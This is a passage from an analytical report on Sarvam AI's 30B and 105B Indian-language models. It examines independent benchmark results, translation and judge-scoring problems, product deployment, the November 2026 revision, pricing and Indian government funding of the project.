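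Sarvam 30B and Qwen3-30B are more evenly matched. Each scores higher on 12 measures and they tie on one, leaving out translation, where something seems to have gone wrong with the Sarvam model. Sarvam 30B is better at mathematics and code, and Qwen3-30B at following instructions. The tested Qwen model is listed as "Qwen3-30B-A3B", the name of the original April 2025 release, so it may be older and weaker than the July 2025 model in Sarvam's tables.

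For Sarvam 30B, the new MILU score roughly agrees with Sarvam's own. Subtracting the 1.5 points that models gained from the audit gives about 73 on the original test, compared with the 76.8 that Sarvam reported. Differences in prompts and settings could easily explain the gap, and Qwen3-30B scores higher than Sarvam 30B in both sets of results.

### Which 105B model was it?

The label "sarvam-105b-1026" matters because Sarvam has changed the 105B weights at least once, but the evaluation doesn't explain the number. Sarvam's November version, 1711, seems to be named after 17 November, with the day first. 1026 can't be a date in that format because there is no 26th month, so it more likely means October 2026. The paper's references list web pages accessed as late as 14 October, which fits.

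It could be the name of an interim version that Sarvam supplied or ran on its API, or a label the testers added to record when they ran the model. The scores make an interim version more likely. When Sarvam later retested its first 105B model on an Indian-language measure, the model scored 30.1, against 79.1 for Sarvam-105B-1711, according to 葉 (2026), in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*. If that measure resembles IndiVibe, a model that scores about 80 on every IndiVibe criterion is much closer to the November version than to the first. But the evaluation describes all its models as open-weight, and Sarvam isn't known to have released any other 105B weights between March and November.

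Until someone settles this, the results for sarvam-105b-1026 can't count as results for the March version of Sarvam 105B. They also don't support the paper's conclusion that the larger Sarvam model does better because of its size. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat point out that it scores nearly 13 points higher than the smaller one on science questions and almost three times as high on a translation test, but if it also had months of extra training, some of that gain isn't due to size.

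### Did Sarvam 30B really fail at translation?

Sarvam 30B has the lowest score of the ten models on all seven translation measures. Most of these measures use chrF or chrF++, which score a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many short strings of characters it shares with a reference translation. chrF++ also counts matching words. On IN22's conversational sentences, Sarvam 30B scores 6.5 when translating from English and 12.2 into English.

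Poor knowledge of the languages can't easily explain scores this low. The same model solves 95.5% of the MATH-500 problems when they are written in Indian languages, and the judge rated it more fluent than five other models on IndiVibe. It must therefore understand the languages reasonably well, and translating from them into English should be easier than translating into them.

The pattern of scores also points to a problem with the output. IN22 has two parts, one with general text and one with conversations. All ten models score lower on the conversations, but the drop for Sarvam 30B is at least three times as large as for any other model:

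| Model | General text into English | Conversation into English | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 34.4 | 12.2 | 22.2 |
| sarvam-105b-1026 | 59.2 | 54.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.0 | 53.1 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B | 45.7 | 40.8 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super (largest drop among the rest) | 56.9 | 49.7 | 7.2 |

Suppose a model is asked to translate the Hindi for "Where are you going?" If it adds two lines of explanation, or answers the question instead of translating it, its output will share very little text with the reference translation. Extra text reduces the overlap more when the reference is short, and a model is more likely to reply to a conversational question than to a sentence from an encyclopedia. Reasoning text left in the answer would also reduce the overlap.

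Another model in the table, Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, gets 83% on translated graduate-level science questions and 95% on MATH-500, but only 15 to 31% on questions from the engineering entrance exam JEE. A model that does so well on the first two tests is unlikely to do so badly on the third, so the same software probably failed to find many of its answers.

Output problems are therefore the most likely explanation for Sarvam 30B's translation scores, but NVIDIA and AI4Bharat don't discuss such problems. Anyone with the weights could settle this by reading a few dozen of the model's translations. A model that can translate but often does something else still isn't much use to customers who need translations without better prompts or some filtering.

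The same explanation is less convincing for Sarvam 30B's other weak results. The scoring of MILU 1.5 allows for differences in answer format, and the model also scored below Qwen3-30B there in Sarvam's own tests. In instruction following, it came last, meeting every requirement in only 45.5% of prompts. Extra text could have broken some rules, such as a word limit, but keeping to a format is part of what that test measures.

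### A lead on one chat test out of three

The results include three tests of open-ended chat, all judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sarvam's models do much better on Sarvam's own test, IndiVibe, than on the other two, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. On IndiVibe, sarvam-105b-1026 beats Gemma 4 31B on three of four criteria, but Gemma wins on all eight criteria in the other two tests. Sarvam 30B scores about twice as high as Qwen3-30B on every IndiVibe criterion but trails it on seven of the eight others.

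Romanized text could be one reason. Half of IndiVibe's prompts are in Latin letters, and models differ enormously in how well they handle them. In a separate experiment, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat trained one model on Malayalam in its own script and another on romanized Malayalam, then gave both school arithmetic problems in romanized Malayalam. The first solved 30% of them and the second solved 73%. If Sarvam's models are good at romanized text, as its earlier Sarvam-M was, IndiVibe measures a real strength that the other tests may miss. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat don't break down their IndiVibe scores by script, though, so this is only a plausible guess.

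The kind of request also affects the results. Arena-Hard consists of difficult requests, and Sarvam 30B did badly on a newer English version too. More than 45% of IndiVibe is general chat, where Sarvam's reported win rates seem to be highest.

A less favourable explanation is that Sarvam knew what its test would reward. It used reinforcement learning to encourage concise, well-structured answers, and IndiVibe has a criterion for verbosity. Training a model to be concise is legitimate, but a developer's test usually reflects the same idea of a good answer as its training. By October, Sarvam had also had seven months to improve its model's performance on prompts it had written, though no published evidence shows that it trained on them. New prompts written by someone else, half of them romanized, would help separate these explanations.

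### How far to trust an LLM judge

An LLM judge makes it affordable to compare thousands of answers in 22 languages, but it must be able to detect errors in those languages. When NVIDIA and AI4Bharat translated test questions, they had a language model grade each translation and accepted those that scored at least 98 out of 100. Native speakers then reviewed a random fifth of the accepted translations and judged only 73.1% of them valid.

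So native speakers rejected more than a quarter of the translations that the judge had rated nearly perfect. Quality varied widely by language. Across all the questions people reviewed, they judged 95.9% of the Nepali ones valid, but only 49.2% of the Urdu ones and 46.6% of the Tamil ones. Grading a translation and choosing between two chat answers are different tasks, but both require a good sense of what sounds natural in the language.

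Judges can also miss a specific improvement. While preparing their training data, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat changed a prompt that had caused a translation model to put Indian numerals into equations and code, where they don't belong. These errors fell from 1,012 to 607, but the judge's average score rose only from 96.0 to 96.1.

On IndiVibe, the judge doesn't seem to separate the four criteria very well, so a model's scores are probably closer to one overall impression than to four separate findings. Qwen3-30B gets 31.4 for usefulness, 31.9 for fluency, 30.0 for language and script, and 32.0 for verbosity. For each of the ten models, the best and worst criteria differ by no more than about seven points, although one would expect some models to be fluent but long-winded. The judge does distinguish between qualities in other tests, such as AlpacaEval, where it gave Gnani's model 4.33 for correctness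 but 1.65 for language quality.

It is not entirely clear how NVIDIA and AI4Bharat scored IndiVibe. They write that the judge graded each answer separately, whereas Sarvam's version compared answers in pairs. But the ten models' scores average between 50 and 52 on each criterion, about what win rates would average if every model had been compared with every other. If the scores are win rates, 83.0 is the percentage of comparisons that sarvam-105b-1026 won against the other nine models, and it would change with a different set of models. The order of the models would mean much the same either way.

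The judge in both evaluations was a Google model, and Google also makes Gemma. A judge might give higher scores to the style of a related model, which would help Gemma on the chat tests. But Gemma also leads Sarvam's models on tests with fixed answers, so a biased judge can't account for most of its advantage.

### What translation does to a question

Translated tests have the advantage that every language gets the same task, so scores are easier to compare. But a fluent translation can still change the task. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat found these problems when they tried translating two English benchmarks with a general prompt:

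- "Except" or "least" can disappear from a question, which reverses the correct answer.
- In genetics, R and r stand for different versions of a gene. Indian scripts have no capital letters, so the two can become identical.
- "Increase" and "decrease" can turn into nearly the same phrase in a list of options.
- A programming problem can confuse a substring with a subsequence, and so ask for a different program.

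In response, they used separate instructions for each benchmark, corrected translations automatically, and had people review everything that still failed. This caught many errors, but people checked only a fifth of the translations that the judge had accepted. If the rest are no better, about 22% of the accepted translations still have some fault, though many of these faults are probably minor, such as a technical term left in English. Since all the models answered the same questions, the faults are more likely to lower scores and make small differences harder to see than to produce a gap of 10 points.

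Questions written in an Indian language from the start can also be flawed. In IndicIFEval, the source of the instruction-following scores, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat found more problems in the questions people had written natively than in the translated ones. The programs that check the answers were also faulty. One was supposed to count how often a given letter appeared, but if the letter was outside the basic Latin alphabet, it counted a random Latin letter instead. In more than 2,000 cases, a checker silently failed to enforce a rule. The scores in the table come from the corrected version.

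Translating a test can't add local content. A mathematics problem works about equally well in Hindi and English, but a question about an Indian land record has no English original to translate. The paper cites earlier research in which models ranked in a different order when the questions depended on culture. Of the tests in this set, MILU and IndicQuest-v2 come closest to covering such knowledge, and Sarvam's models don't lead on either.

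### Conversation and knowledge are different skills

The tests also rank the models differently because they measure different skills. MILU is multiple choice, so a model can score well even if it writes clumsy Tamil. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Super has the best MILU score of the ten models, 90.1, but its IndiVibe fluency score is only 49.5, lower than five of the others. Sarvam 30B shows the opposite pattern, ranking ninth on MILU but fifth for IndiVibe usefulness.

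This fits Sarvam's aim of making the 30B good at conversation, and a model of that size can store only a limited number of facts. Natural Marathi may matter more than factual knowledge for a customer-service agent that looks up account details, but factual knowledge would matter more for a student preparing for a civil-service exam.

IndicQuest-v2 tests knowledge of facts about India in both English and Indian languages, so it shows how much harder it is for a model to recall them when the language changes. Sarvam 30B's score drops from 45.8 in English to 36.6 in Indian languages, and sarvam-105b-1026's drops from 59.3 to 51.2. Gemma 4 31B, a general model, drops only from 65.4 to 61.8. Both Sarvam models lose more than twice as many points as Gemma, despite their special focus on Indian languages.

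### Questions about a database

*IndicDBBench* (Dawar, Karanth and colleagues, 2026) tests a more practical skill and gives a similar result. It measures how well models turn a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It uses 20 databases with 237 tables, built from Indian government data. One question asks which districts in Chhattisgarh had a rice yield above 828.55 kg per hectare in 1970. A model's query counts as correct if it returns the same results as the reference query. The names of tables and columns stay in English in every version, as in the original data.

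Sarvam 105B took a sample of 500 tasks in seven versions. Dawar and colleagues don't say which version of the model they used.

| Model | English | Average of five Indian languages | Points lost | Share of English score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 20.0% | 13.0% | 7.0 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.2% | 30.6% | 18.6 | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.8% | 44.3% | 6.5 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.2% | 48.1% | 6.1 | 11% |

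The five languages are Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. In Hinglish, Sarvam 105B scored 15.8%.

Sarvam 105B lost 7.0 points in the Indian languages and Gemma 3 lost 18.6, but Sarvam 105B started from a much lower English score. It lost about a third of that score, nearly as large a share as Gemma 3 lost and roughly three times the share lost by the two OpenAI models. Gemma 3 also answered more than twice as many questions correctly in the Indian languages as Sarvam 105B did. This is surprising because Sarvam 30B easily beats the same Gemma model in Sarvam's general tests.

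The 20% in English is suspiciously low for a model that does well on other coding tests. The model may be weak at SQL, or the test settings may have lowered its score. Dawar and colleagues ran their main tests at a temperature of 0, while Sarvam ran its coding tests at 1.0. Some reasoning models get stuck repeating themselves at 0. If this spoiled the same share of answers in every language, it would lower the absolute scores and the points lost but not change the share lost, so the last column is safer to rely on.

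Mistranslated questions probably aren't the main reason for the drop. Native speakers' judgments imply that about 8% of the translations into the five languages changed the meaning, ranging from 5.0% in Hindi to 12.7% in Marathi. But for the study's four main models, Dawar and colleagues found that the drop from English was no smaller on the best-translated third of the questions (12.2 points) than on the worst-translated third (11.1 points).

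Tokenization seems to matter more. The main models lost more accuracy in languages where their tokenizers needed more tokens for the same question. Telugu needed the most, six times as many as English. Sarvam 105B lost 40% of its English score in Telugu, even though its tokenizer is far more efficient in that language than most.

### The smaller languages

Most of these tests cover only the larger languages. IndicDBBench covers five Indian languages, MILU covers ten, and the translated MATH-500 problems cover twelve. Apart from translation tests, IndiVibe is the only test here that covers all 22 scheduled languages, so Sarvam's claim about languages such as Bodo, Dogri and Santali depends largely on its own prompts and an LLM judge. The judge is also likely to have the least training data in these languages.

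There is indirect evidence that Sarvam could have a real advantage in them. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat tested several systems at translating from English before choosing one for their training data, including Sarvam-Translate, the company's small translation model from 2025. On the chrF++ scale, with Gemma 4 31B in its standard setting without reasoning, the results include:

| Target language | Sarvam-Translate | Gemma 4 31B |
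|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 57.3 | 55.5 |
| Tamil | 53.8 | 51.0 |
| Konkani | 41.0 | 30.3 |
| Santali | 32.0 | 21.6 |
| Bodo | 45.0 | 19.5 |

Sarvam-Translate has 4 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as Gemma 4 31B, and its lead over the larger model grows from about two points in Hindi to more than 25 in Bodo. It is a separate model built only for translation, so this result isn't evidence of how well Sarvam 30B or 105B perform. The result does show that Sarvam had good data for several small languages before it trained those two models.

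IndicParam, a benchmark designed for low-resource Indian languages, would be a natural way to test Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B in those languages. It came out in 2025, before Sarvam launched the two models, and there seem to be no published IndicParam scores for either.

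## What use in products and later revisions show

Sarvam has put both models into products, but the public figures for them mostly measure sales, interest and price rather than quality. The November 2026 revision of the 105B is more informative because Sarvam published scores for the old weights beside those for the new ones, and the old weights scored low on these tests.

### Where the models run

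At the March release, Sarvam 30B powered Samvaad, the company's platform for phone and chat agents, and Sarvam 105B powered the chat app Indus. The AI Track's *Indian AI Startup Sarvam Debuts 105B Sovereign Model and Indus Beta* describes Indus as a limited beta at the time.

In July 2026 Sarvam AI withdrew the 30B from its API and told developers to move to the 105B, which became the company's only chat model. The 30B, which Sarvam had designed for real-time conversation, had been sold as a service for about four months. Its weights are still available for download, so customers can run it on their own machines.

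In the same month, Sarvam let outside developers build phone agents on its platform, which it had previously run only internally. Sarvam now recommends a variant called sarvam-105b-conversations for these agents. It never reasons before replying, because callers won't wait, and its context window is 32,000 tokens instead of 128,000. 葉 reports that Samvaad uses the revised 105B too. The larger model has probably replaced the 30B there, though Sarvam may still use the 30B for some customers.

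Sarvam hasn't explained the withdrawal. It doesn't prove that the 30B performed badly, because Sarvam may simply have found it easier to serve one model than two. But Sarvam preferred the 105B for work in which speed matters, even though it needs about four times as much arithmetic per token. This weakens the idea that the 30B was the more practical model.

### What a phone agent shows about its language model

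A phone agent handles each turn of a call in three steps:

1. A speech recogniser converts the caller's words into text.
2. The language model reads the conversation so far and writes a reply, or uses a tool such as an account lookup.
3. A speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud.

Sarvam makes all three parts of the voice agent. Artificial Analysis notes that the company announced a speech recogniser, Saaras v3, and a speech synthesiser, Bulbul v3, alongside the two language models. A customer may like the agent mainly for its voice, and a wrong answer may result from the recogniser mishearing an account number.

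The language model also accounts for only a small part of the price of a phone agent. NVIDIA's simulated voice agents averaged 3,584 input tokens and 128 output tokens per request. At the rates in Sarvam AI's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits*, one such reply costs about ₹0.04. Five replies a minute would cost ₹0.20, less than half the ₹0.49 a minute that Sarvam charges for speech recognition alone. An earlier copy of that page advertises complete agents from ₹3 a minute. Even strong sales of phone agents would therefore be weak evidence of the model's quality.

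A controlled comparison would give much better evidence of how good the models are than call volumes do. Sarvam's platform now has a trial feature that splits outgoing calls among two to five versions of an agent, and Sarvam AI suggests using it to test a new greeting or prompt. If a bank used Sarvam's model for half its calls and Gemma 4 for the other half, with the agent otherwise unchanged, it could compare how many customers got what they needed without asking for a person.

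One of Sarvam's largest published usage figures is for Sarvam Vision, a separate model that reads documents. The Free Press Journal reports that customers had digitised more than 35 million pages with it. This is evidence of demand for the company's services, but not for Sarvam 30B or 105B.

### Prism, a decision model built on the 105B

Prism is better evidence that the 105B is a useful base for other work. Sarvam launched it with open weights on 4 November 2026, as reported in webindia123's *Sarvam launches AI decision model with 44-millisecond response time* (2026). According to the Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time*, Sarvam built it on the 105B. Prism came out before Sarvam-105B-1711, so Sarvam probably used an earlier set of weights.

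A company gives Prism a description of a situation, a question and the possible answers, and Prism returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Suppose a caller who owes money says "haan, kal kar dunga" ("yes, I'll do it tomorrow"). The company could ask whether the caller has promised to pay, refused or misunderstood, and Prism might return 85%, 5% and 10%.

Sarvam describes Prism's probabilities as calibrated, meaning that about 85% of the answers it gives a probability of 85% should be correct. A company could then act on the confident decisions and send the others to a person. Calibration would be valuable in a relative of Sarvam 105B, which usually guessed when it didn't know a fact in Artificial Analysis's tests. Anyone with the weights and a few thousand labelled cases can check the calibration.

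The reported response time of 44 milliseconds is plausible because Prism only processes its input and skips the slow decoding stage. Sarvam charges ₹4 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so a decision about a 1,000-token case costs ₹0.004. Each extra question about the same case adds only its own tokens to the input.

The Free Press Journal also reports a benchmark score of 71.8 for Prism, but this means little without the names of the tests and the scores of other decision models. Prism's existence shows that Sarvam could adapt the 105B to a new task, but not how well it did so.

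### Downloads, investors and customers

By 3 December 2026, the government repository AIKosh had counted 764 downloads of the 105B (about three a day since March) and 221 of the 30B (fewer than one a day). These numbers are low, but the site gets little traffic. Two small versions of Google's Gemma 3 had only 10 and 13 downloads there. Most developers get models from Hugging Face, so the AIKosh count is a poor measure of total interest.

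Download counts also don't show whether anyone ran the model. This matters especially for the 105B, whose original weights need about 212 GB of memory. Its page had 13,472 views, or 18 for every download, and some of the people who downloaded it must have lacked the hardware to run it.

HCLTech, an Indian technology services company, led Sarvam's $234 million funding round in June 2026. The investors bought a share of the whole company, including its speech and document products and its standing with the government. They may also have seen unpublished customer data. Their decision is some evidence that Sarvam had a promising business, but very weak evidence about whether its model beats Qwen's or Google's.

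In November, it was still unclear whether Sarvam would succeed commercially. The company had just hired Sashikumar Sreedharan, the former head of Google Cloud in India, as president and chief business officer. According to Business Today's *Sarvam’s next big bet* (2026), the bigger test is turning the company's research into a sustainable global business.

Customers may also choose Sarvam for reasons that benchmarks don't cover. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, describes the company's strategy as making localisation and deployment part of the product. 葉 writes that Sarvam is aiming the revised model at banks, government departments and others with sensitive data. A bank that has to keep records on its own machines can't use a closed foreign model, however good it is. It can use Gemma or Qwen, though, so Sarvam's model and support should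 be compared with theirs.

### What users have reported

The best-supported complaint about the models is that they invent facts. Build Fast with AI, a site for people learning to build AI applications, reports that users of the programming forum Hacker News found invented facts in the 105B's answers. On its own, this second-hand account of a few people's trials can't show how often the problem occurs, because people are more likely to post about mistakes than correct answers. But it agrees with the high rate of wrong answers that Artificial Analysis found.

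The same site mentions that users noticed a knowledge cutoff of June 2025. Sarvam gives the same date, so the cutoff isn't a defect. A user asking in March 2026 about the previous month's news should have expected the model to lack that information, but it is a problem if the model answers anyway.

In the spring, Open Source For You described developers' complaints about tooling. A model can be hard to install and still give good answers, but that distinction may not matter much to a small company without specialist engineers.

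Sarvam's API settings could also give users a worse impression of the models than the benchmarks do. The API allows at most 4,096 new tokens per request on the Starter plan and 16,384 on the Pro plan. If a developer sets no limit, one of its two interfaces stops at 2,048. Reasoning counts towards these limits, and Sarvam warns in its documentation that a small limit can leave no room for the visible answer. The Pro limit is a quarter of what Sarvam allowed in its March tests of mathematics and knowledge.

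### The November revision

Sarvam announced Sarvam-105B-1711, which has the same number of parameters as the first version, on 22 November 2026. Kanchwala writes in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model, Claims Google-Level Performance* that the company is also releasing recipes for running and training the model, which could help others adapt it.

The main evidence of improvement comes from two comparisons in Sarvam's internal testing. The average score on eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 for the first version to 73.9 for the new one, and the score on a measure of Indian-language ability rose from 30.1 to 79.1. The model card cautions that these results are not independent audits from real settings such as banks, call centres or government offices.

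If the Indian-language measure is one of the eight tests, the improvement was broad. Its 49-point rise would add only about 6 points to the eight-test average, which rose by 31, so the other seven tests must have risen by nearly 29 points each on average, from about 44 to 73. This is consistent with Sarvam's description of gains in instruction following, chat, tool use and Indian languages.

Gains this large with no change in model size suggest that the first version had fixable faults. A model that can book an appointment may still fail a test because it calls the tool in the wrong format or doesn't follow an instruction. Further training can correct such errors much faster than it can add knowledge. Alternatively, Sarvam may have trained the new version on tasks much like its internal tests, in which case the gain would be smaller on other people's tasks. Running both versions on new tasks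 would show which explanation is right, and outsiders can do this because the first version's weights are public.

The revision also makes API results harder to interpret. Sarvam kept the model's name when it moved the API to the new weights, so a researcher who tested "sarvam-105b" in October and again in December tested two different models. Sarvam still advertises the March scores in its API documentation, including the 90% win rate in Indian languages, without stating that they came from the older weights.

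### How a 90% win rate and a score of 30.1 can both be true

Sarvam published the 90% figure in March and the 30.1 figure in November, but both are for the first version of Sarvam 105B. Comparing the 90% with the later 79.1 could mislead a reader into thinking the model had become worse.

The March number is a win rate from IndiVibe, so it depends on the opponents. A simple model of such comparisons gives each competitor a strength, here a and b:

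chance that A beats B = a / (a + b)

If the March opponents have a strength of 1, a model that beats them 90% of the time has a strength of 9. For that model to win only 30.1% of the time, its new opponents would need a strength of about 21, which means they would beat the March opponents in 95% of comparisons. This is possible, because Sarvam chose the March opponents and much better small models came out during 2026.

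Sarvam 30B won 89% of comparisons in Sarvam's own test, but it scored 63.1 for usefulness when NVIDIA and AI4Bharat ran IndiVibe with other models and a newer judge. If that score is also a win rate, the opponents would have to be nearly five times as strong to explain the drop by this formula. To explain the 105B's fall from 90% to 30.1, they would have to be 21 times as strong. Better opponents could explain a good part of that fall, but probably not all of it.

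The November measure may not be a win rate. The press accounts include neither its name nor its scoring rule. It might count an answer as correct only if it meets a fixed standard, such as staying in the caller's language and script throughout. In that case, a model that answers ten questions in Marathi more helpfully than a weak rival, but slips into English in seven of the answers, could win all ten comparisons and still pass only three of the ten checks.

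The test settings could also have contributed. Sarvam built its first 105B as a reasoning model, but phone agents normally run with reasoning turned off. If Sarvam tested both versions with reasoning off, the older one was running in a mode it had less training for. That would be a fair test for call centres, but not for uses where people can wait for the model to reason.

The March and November numbers therefore can't measure the same thing in the same way. Comparing 30.1 with 79.1 is more useful, since Sarvam presents both as results on one measure. The difference suggests a large improvement on whatever the company measured, and that the "state-of-the-art" claim in March depended heavily on the choice of test, because the same weights left so much room for improvement by November.

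### The comparison with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite

Sarvam claims that the new model performs comparably to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at less than a fifth of the price, according to Faisal. Kanchwala cites scores from a post on X by a user called Pratham: 73.9 for Sarvam-105B-1711, 74.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 66.3 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The score for Sarvam is identical to the company's internal result, so Pratham probably took the figures from Sarvam rather than rerunning the tests, although Kanchwala calls the post independent.

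A difference of 0.1 points is too small to matter, so "comparable" fairly describes the averages. But the models may not be interchangeable, since one could be better at tool use and the other at following instructions without the averages showing it. Sarvam also chose the eight tests, and tests of mathematics, science or factual knowledge might give a different result.

At launch, Kumar compared the first 105B with Gemini Flash. Kumar now calls Sarvam's model "one of the best Flash-Lite class models, open or closed", comparing it with a class of lighter, cheaper models. This comparison is more modest and more sensible for a model with about 10 billion active parameters. The company's chart also includes Gemma 4 31B, a comparison that may matter more to customers who want to run a model themselves, since Google's Flash-Lite has no public weights.

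Sarvam also says that the model sets a new "Pareto frontier" in its class. A model is on this frontier if no competitor beats it on accuracy or price without being worse on the other. The claim therefore depends on the model's price as much as on its scores, and Sarvam can change the price at any time.

### Running it on one graphics card

The revision comes in a 65 GB version that runs on a single NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, a graphics card with 96 GB of memory. Its compressed format, NVFP4, stores most parameters in 4 bits and adds a shared 8-bit scaling number for every 16 of them. That averages 4.5 bits per parameter, or about 60 GB for 106 billion parameters. Keeping a few sensitive parts at higher precision would account for the remaining 5 GB or so.

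About 31 GB remains for the KV cache and working memory. At 36.9 KB per token, a conversation of 32,768 tokens uses 1.2 GB, so one card could hold roughly 20 such conversations at once with some memory to spare. The 8-bit copy of the first version needed two data-centre chips. A company that wants to keep its data in-house can therefore start with much less hardware, which is probably the most practical improvement in the release.

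Compressing a model by rounding its parameters to 4 bits can make its answers slightly worse, and the loss may differ between Hindi and a language with less training data, such as Odia. Scores for the full weights may not carry over to the 65 GB version, so a buyer should test that version itself.

葉 writes that the context window has grown to 160,000 tokens, but Sarvam's API still limits requests to 128K. The larger figure may be the maximum in the configuration file. DeepSeek-V3, whose design Sarvam followed, stretches 4,096 positions by a factor of 40 to get 163,840, or 160K, and Sarvam uses the same factor.

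### A price cut after a price rise

According to press accounts, Sarvam cut its blended price, which assumes a certain mix of input and output, from $0.44 to $0.15 per million tokens. At current token prices, three parts input to one part output costs ₹13.75, the figure Faisal reports, or about $0.15. Kanchwala applies the $0.15 to the output price of ₹25, but ₹25 is about $0.27 at the same exchange rate.

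The prices before the cut are harder to confirm. The table shows the current rates, the rates that apparently applied just before the cut, and the rates in Sarvam AI's *Pricing*, a list from July. All prices are in rupees per million tokens. The last column assumes that 80% of the tokens are cached input (text the server has recently processed and kept), 10% are new input and 10% are output.

| Price list | Input | Cached input | Output | Three parts input, one part output | Mostly cached |
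|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 4 | 2.50 | 16 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| Before the November cut | 15 | 5 | 60 | 26.25 | 11.50 |
| After the cut | 10 | 0.25 | 25 | 13.75 | 3.70 |

The middle list gives a blended price of about $0.29 instead of $0.44, which makes the cut 48% instead of two-thirds. Sarvam may have started from a different price or used a different mix. A cut of about half would fit its statement that it had doubled the number of tokens the model generates per second on one GPU, since that roughly halves the hardware cost per token.

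Whether Sarvam's model became cheaper in 2026 depends on how a customer uses it. The new price is nearly twice July's for the usual mix, but slightly lower for work that reuses a lot of text, such as a phone agent that sends the same instructions with every turn.

Sarvam charges less for its own model than for the others it hosts. At the three-to-one mix, GLM-5.3 Flash costs ₹21.38 on its platform, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ₹24.25 and Gemma 4 31B ₹48.75. But Sarvam sets all of these prices, and the rate for its own model is an introductory one that ends with 2026. If the rate then returned to the earlier list price, the blended price would rise from less than a fifth to about a third of the $0.85 that Pratham gives for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

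## Public money and the claim of a sovereign model

The Indian government arranged for Sarvam to use 4,096 NVIDIA H100 chips for six months and paid at least part of the rent, which came to about Rs 247 crore (2.47 billion rupees, or $27 million). In return, the government can use the resulting models for public purposes and, according to press reports, will get a small stake in the company. The evidence supports Sarvam's claim that it trained the models itself in India, but not a claim of independence from foreign technology, because Sarvam used American chips and software and some American data.

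### What the government provided

The government invited proposals for Indian AI models on 30 January 2025 and received 506 over three rounds, according to IndiaAI, the agency that runs the mission. It chose Sarvam first, on 26 April. *Sarvam AI Selected to Build India's First Homegrown LLM*, published by siliconindia, reports that there were 67 applicants at that stage.

As the blog veda.ng explains, IndiaAI mostly approves private data-centre companies, sends them users and subsidises the rent, instead of buying chips itself. Sarvam's chips came from one of these companies, Yotta Data Services, so the support reached Sarvam mainly as computing time. By the rough estimate above, the two final pre-training runs needed only about a week on that many chips, which left ample time for experiments, failed runs and later training.

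The sources differ on how much of the cost the government covered. The Press Information Bureau puts the "financial and compute support" for Sarvam at Rs 246.72 crore. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* puts the project's total cost at almost the same figure, with a subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore, or 40%.

The rental price suggests that Rs 247 crore is the whole cost. Using 4,096 chips for six months comes to about 18 million chip-hours, so Rs 247 crore works out to roughly Rs 137 per chip-hour. That is between the lowest bids in the government's tender for this chip, which were Rs 134.10 an hour on a monthly contract and Rs 153 on demand, according to veda.ng.

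The government's share could be any of three figures. PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026) says startups get up to 25% of their computing costs covered through grants and equity.

| Government's share | Source | Amount for Sarvam |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | PIB, on startups in general | Up to Rs 62 crore |
| 40% | Outlook Business, on Sarvam's grant | Rs 99 crore |
| 100% | Outlook Business, on a later offer for foundation models | Rs 247 crore |

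The 40% figure is the best supported for the original grant because it comes with an amount for Sarvam. If the government later extended the full subsidy to Sarvam, the bureau's figure would also be a correct measure of support.

Sarvam's full rent equals 2.4% of the mission's five-year budget of Rs 10,372 crore, and a 40% subsidy equals less than 1%. Agrawal (2024), in *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute*, reports that 44% of the budget is for computing capacity and 19% for the centre that funds Indian models. Another project, BharatGen, led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay, won Rs 988.6 crore (The Tribune), four times Sarvam's full rent.

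IndiaAI has also received much less money than its budget. It had received Rs 400.94 crore by 9 February 2026, a week and a half before Sarvam's launch, according to a parliamentary reply cited by veda.ng.

### The terms

The call for proposals, which the newspaper Janmabhumi printed in full, lets the developer keep the intellectual property but gives the government a perpetual licence for public use. The government pays in instalments tied to milestones, as grants or computing credits, and may later take shares by mutual agreement. Abhishek Singh, a senior official at the IT ministry, likewise said in Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission* that companies can make money from the models and the government can use them freely for the public good.

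This licence adds little for the March models, because the Apache licence already lets anyone use them. It would matter more if Sarvam used the grant to build a closed model.

Kumar has described the grant as compute in exchange for equity. The Free Press Journal, citing The Economic Times, reports that Sarvam issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are loans that must turn into shares. The expected stake is 1 to 2%, worth $15 million to $30 million at Sarvam's valuation of about $1.5 billion. A 40% subsidy was worth about $11 million, so the government may have made a profit on paper. However, the contracts are not public, and there seems to be no official confirmation that the government has received its shares.

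### What Sarvam promised and what it delivered

The promises changed during 2025. The day after the selection, Hindustan Times' *Govt picks Sarvam to lead India's LLM development effort* (2025) reported a plan for a model with 70 billion parameters. NeGD (2025), the government's National e-Governance Division, later described an open-source model with 120 billion parameters. Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam AI to Build India’s First Homegrown GenAI Platform in Six Months* (2025) reported a six-month schedule. Sarvam (2025) promised three versions: Large for advanced reasoning, Small for real-time use and Edge for phones and other devices.

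| | Promised in 2025 | Delivered by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion, later 120 billion | 30 billion and 105 billion |
| Time | Six months | Launch after almost ten months |
| Versions | Large, Small and Edge | Models for the first two roles |
| Access | Closed at first, later open source | Open weights, without the training data or full training code |
| Voice | A model "designed for voice" | Text models that work with separate speech models |

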